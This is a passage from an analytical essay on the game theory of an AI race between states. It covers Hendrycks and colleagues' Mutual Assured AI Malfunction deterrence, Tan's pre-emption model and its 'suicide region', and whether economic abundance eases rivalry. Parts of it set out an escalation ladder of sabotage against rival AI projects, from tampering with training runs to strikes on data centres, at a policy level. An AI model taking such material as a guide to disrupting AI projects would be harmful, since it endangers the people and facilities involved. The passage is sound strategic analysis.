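Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state could stop a rival's AI project without a war. They describe steps that escalate from spying to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the building and, finally, broader hostilities. They expect the lower steps to be enough. They think defence is hard because burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

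"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that any state that tries to gain an AI monopoly can expect its rivals to disable the project. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper uses the same reasoning to oppose a government-led race for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has proposed on the model of the Manhattan Project. It argues that satellites could easily see the project's facility and that China would have no reason to wait for it to succeed.

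In the terms used here, Hendrycks and colleagues assume that an attack has a small fixed cost K, which matters less as the prize V grows. But if sabotage escalates to a general war, the loss may grow with V. Suppose a state expects 50% of V if it disables the rival's project and 40% if it doesn't. Sabotage costs 5 and always works, but with some probability it leads to a nuclear war that leaves the state with 10% of V.

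| Chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war | When sabotage is better than waiting |
|---|---|
| 0 | V above 50 |
| 10% | V above about 83 |
| 20% | V above 250 |
| 25% or more | never |

A valuable enough future makes sabotage worthwhile only if the risk of escalation is below 25%. Much of *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore about keeping that risk low. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services.

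Critics doubt that the threat of attack is the best way to keep the peace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. RAND's related strategy, AGI Rideout, would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite on resilience. They want both sides to stay vulnerable, and they compare hardened data centres to the missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972. Hardening makes sabotage less likely to work and so less tempting. But it also removes the rival's means of stopping a project it fears, which may push the rival to attack before the defences are ready.

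*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China's response depends on whether it believes American artificial superintelligence (ASI) would disempower it, which is related to, but different from, whether it actually would. China can probably follow American progress through espionage, but influential people there seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China may not see the danger in time for deterrence.

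### A catastrophe that both sides bear

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments in a race to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI if the alternative is falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) gives a mathematical reason why such a risk might not slow anyone down.

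His model is a pre-emption game. Two players compete to deploy AGI first, and the one that does is the leader. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Deploying also costs the leader a fixed amount I. In the simplest version the follower gets no part of the prize, so

Lead = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follow = −(1 − π)D

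The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the term with D is the same whether a player leads or follows. The payoff from leading therefore exceeds the payoff from following by πV − I, and a player prefers to lead whenever the prize V is above I/π. If π = 0.8 and I = 16, that threshold is 20, so a player would prefer to lead for a prize of 100.

| | D = 500 | D = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | −36 | −936 |
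| Follow | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of leading | 64 | 64 |
| Prize above which leading beats following | 20 | 20 |
| Prize above which deploying beats a world where nobody deploys | 145 | 1,270 |

Tan calls the range of prizes between the last two rows the "suicide region". With D = 500, both players race for any prize between 20 and 145, although each expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed. A worse catastrophe widens this range without making either player more cautious. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back keeps the status quo. The state's payoff from waiting is 0 instead of −(1 − π)D, so a larger D does discourage it from striking first.

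D cancels for a different reason than V does in the running example. There, V multiplies the value of both options, so dividing by V removes it, provided everything grows together. D is added to both options, so subtracting removes it, provided both players face the same expected loss whoever moves first. In Tan's model, the choice can change if only the prize grows. A player facing a prize of 10 would rather follow, but if the prize rises to 100 and I stays at 16, it races. If V, D and I all grow tenfold, the choice stays the same.

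#### When the catastrophe matters again

The catastrophe does not affect the choice in Tan's model because he compares leading with following, so each player assumes that the other will deploy. He defends this as a description of a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race and restraint by both sides becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is mainly about whether one side's restraint can make the other hold back, because D counts in full if it can.

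In Tan's model, more time spent on safety research also makes the system safer. If one more year raised π from 0.8 to 0.83, then with D = 500 each player's expected loss from a catastrophe would fall by 15, but only if both waited. A player that waits alone loses the prize to its rival.

D also re-enters the calculation if one side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a player believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.78. With D = 500, leading is worth an extra 0.02 × 500 = 10, and the prize needed to make the player race falls from 20 to 7.5. With D = 5,000, leading is worth an extra 100, and the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". The people most afraid of the technology can therefore have the strongest reason to rush if they trust themselves more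 than their rivals. Someone who thought the rival slightly safer would have a reason to hold back, by the same formula.

Tan's players can only deploy or wait. Suppose a state too far behind to deploy first could also permanently sabotage the leader. With D = 500, the state loses 100 by following, so it would accept a loss of up to 100 to sabotage the leader. With D = 5,000, it would accept a loss of up to 1,000. A shared catastrophe that does nothing to discourage racing is therefore still a strong reason to attack a rival who is racing, whatever the prize is worth.

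Tan suggests two remedies. A regulator could make the leader liable for an extra 2D if a catastrophe happened, so that it would count the harm to both players. With D = 500, the leader would then deploy only if the prize were above 270. Alternatively, the leader could share the prize. If the follower got 40%, leading would be better than following only if the prize were above 100. That threshold would reach 270 at a share of about 46%, and it rises without limit as the share approaches one half.

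Both remedies are easier to apply to companies than to states. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after an event that ended civilisation, but thinks liability would still deter deployment beforehand. It is hard to see who would impose liability on a great power. Sharing the prize raises the problem at the centre of Fearon's model, because the leader would have to keep its promise after it had won.

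His claim that smaller disasters won't slow the race also seems too strong. A limited accident might raise players' estimate of D, which cancels out, but it should also lower their estimate of π, which doesn't. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the prize that triggers the race rises from 20 to 32, a small change toward caution.

### The assumptions side by side

| Study | Does the prize grow with AI's value? | Does the damage grow? | Do the odds shift? | What is under threat? |
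|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burdette and Demelash | Leaders may expect explosive growth, but V is not a separate variable | Depends on the kind of attack | Yes, this is the first variable | Wealth, influence or survival |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The prize is a monopoly on power, not a share of wealth | Little, if sabotage stays contained | Yes, perhaps suddenly | Survival |
| Patell and Guest | The gains from exploiting a lead may be enormous | Possible nuclear war, not tied to V | Perhaps, if a decisive advantage is possible | Survival |
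| Tan | Yes, and the winner takes nearly all of it | D is separate from V and the same for both sides | The leader wins outright | Both, counted in the same units |
| Drexler | Yes, a thousandfold | Conflict could stop the growth | Not part of the argument | Wealth |

### Would abundance calm the rivalry or sharpen it?

Drexler expects growth on this scale to make a reasonable share more attractive than a bid for everything. His case is stronger if an attack that ends the rival's project also ends the growth it would have brought. Suppose two states hold 50 units each, and a project in the first would multiply the total. The second could expect 10% of the new total, unless the first used its new power to destroy it. If the second sabotaged the project, it would prevent the growth for good and be left with 45 units.

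The next table shows how high the risk of the winner destroying the second state could be before the second state preferred sabotage. It uses the utility functions built with Jones's method, in which being alive has a value of its own.

| Utility | Total grows 10-fold | 1,000-fold | Million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Logarithm | 12% | 48% | 68% |
| γ = 2 | 9% | 16% | 16% |

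In every row, a richer future makes the state more tolerant of its rival's project, although with γ = 2 the effect soon levels off. Hendrycks and colleagues also see the benefits of AI as a reason to ease the standoff. States that want those benefits have an incentive to accept inspections, because a transparent project is less likely to provoke an attack.

Those who expect sharper rivalry can answer that sabotage usually delays a technology and seldom ends it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the likely result as a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. Suppose sabotage delays the growth by ten years, after which the two states share it equally. At a discount factor of 0.98 a year, the delay reduces its value by about 18%, so the second state can expect a share worth 41% of the enlarged total instead of 10%. This table gives the highest risk of its own destruction that the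 second state would accept to get the larger share, if it didn't expect the winner to destroy it.

| Utility | Total grows 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47% | 75% |
| Logarithm | 17% | 11% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 0.05% |

With linear values, a richer future now makes the state more willing to gamble. With the other two, it makes the state more cautious, because 10% of a vast total is already plenty. So if sabotage only delays the growth, the argument that a richer future sharpens rivalry depends on decision-makers continuing to value extra resources or fearing that the winner won't leave them the 10%.

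Patell and Guest give a reason for that fear. A promise of restraint is credible if breaking it would cost more than the winner could gain, but massive economic growth could make sums that look very large today trivial. Suppose the United States would forfeit $5 trillion by breaking a promise but gain 4% of world output. With output at $100 trillion, the gain is $4 trillion and the promise holds. With output a thousand times larger, the gain is $4,000 trillion and the $5 trillion penalty is far too small to deter. A penalty of 5% of world output would keep pace with growth, but other countries would have to be able to collect it from a state that had just become far stronger than they were.
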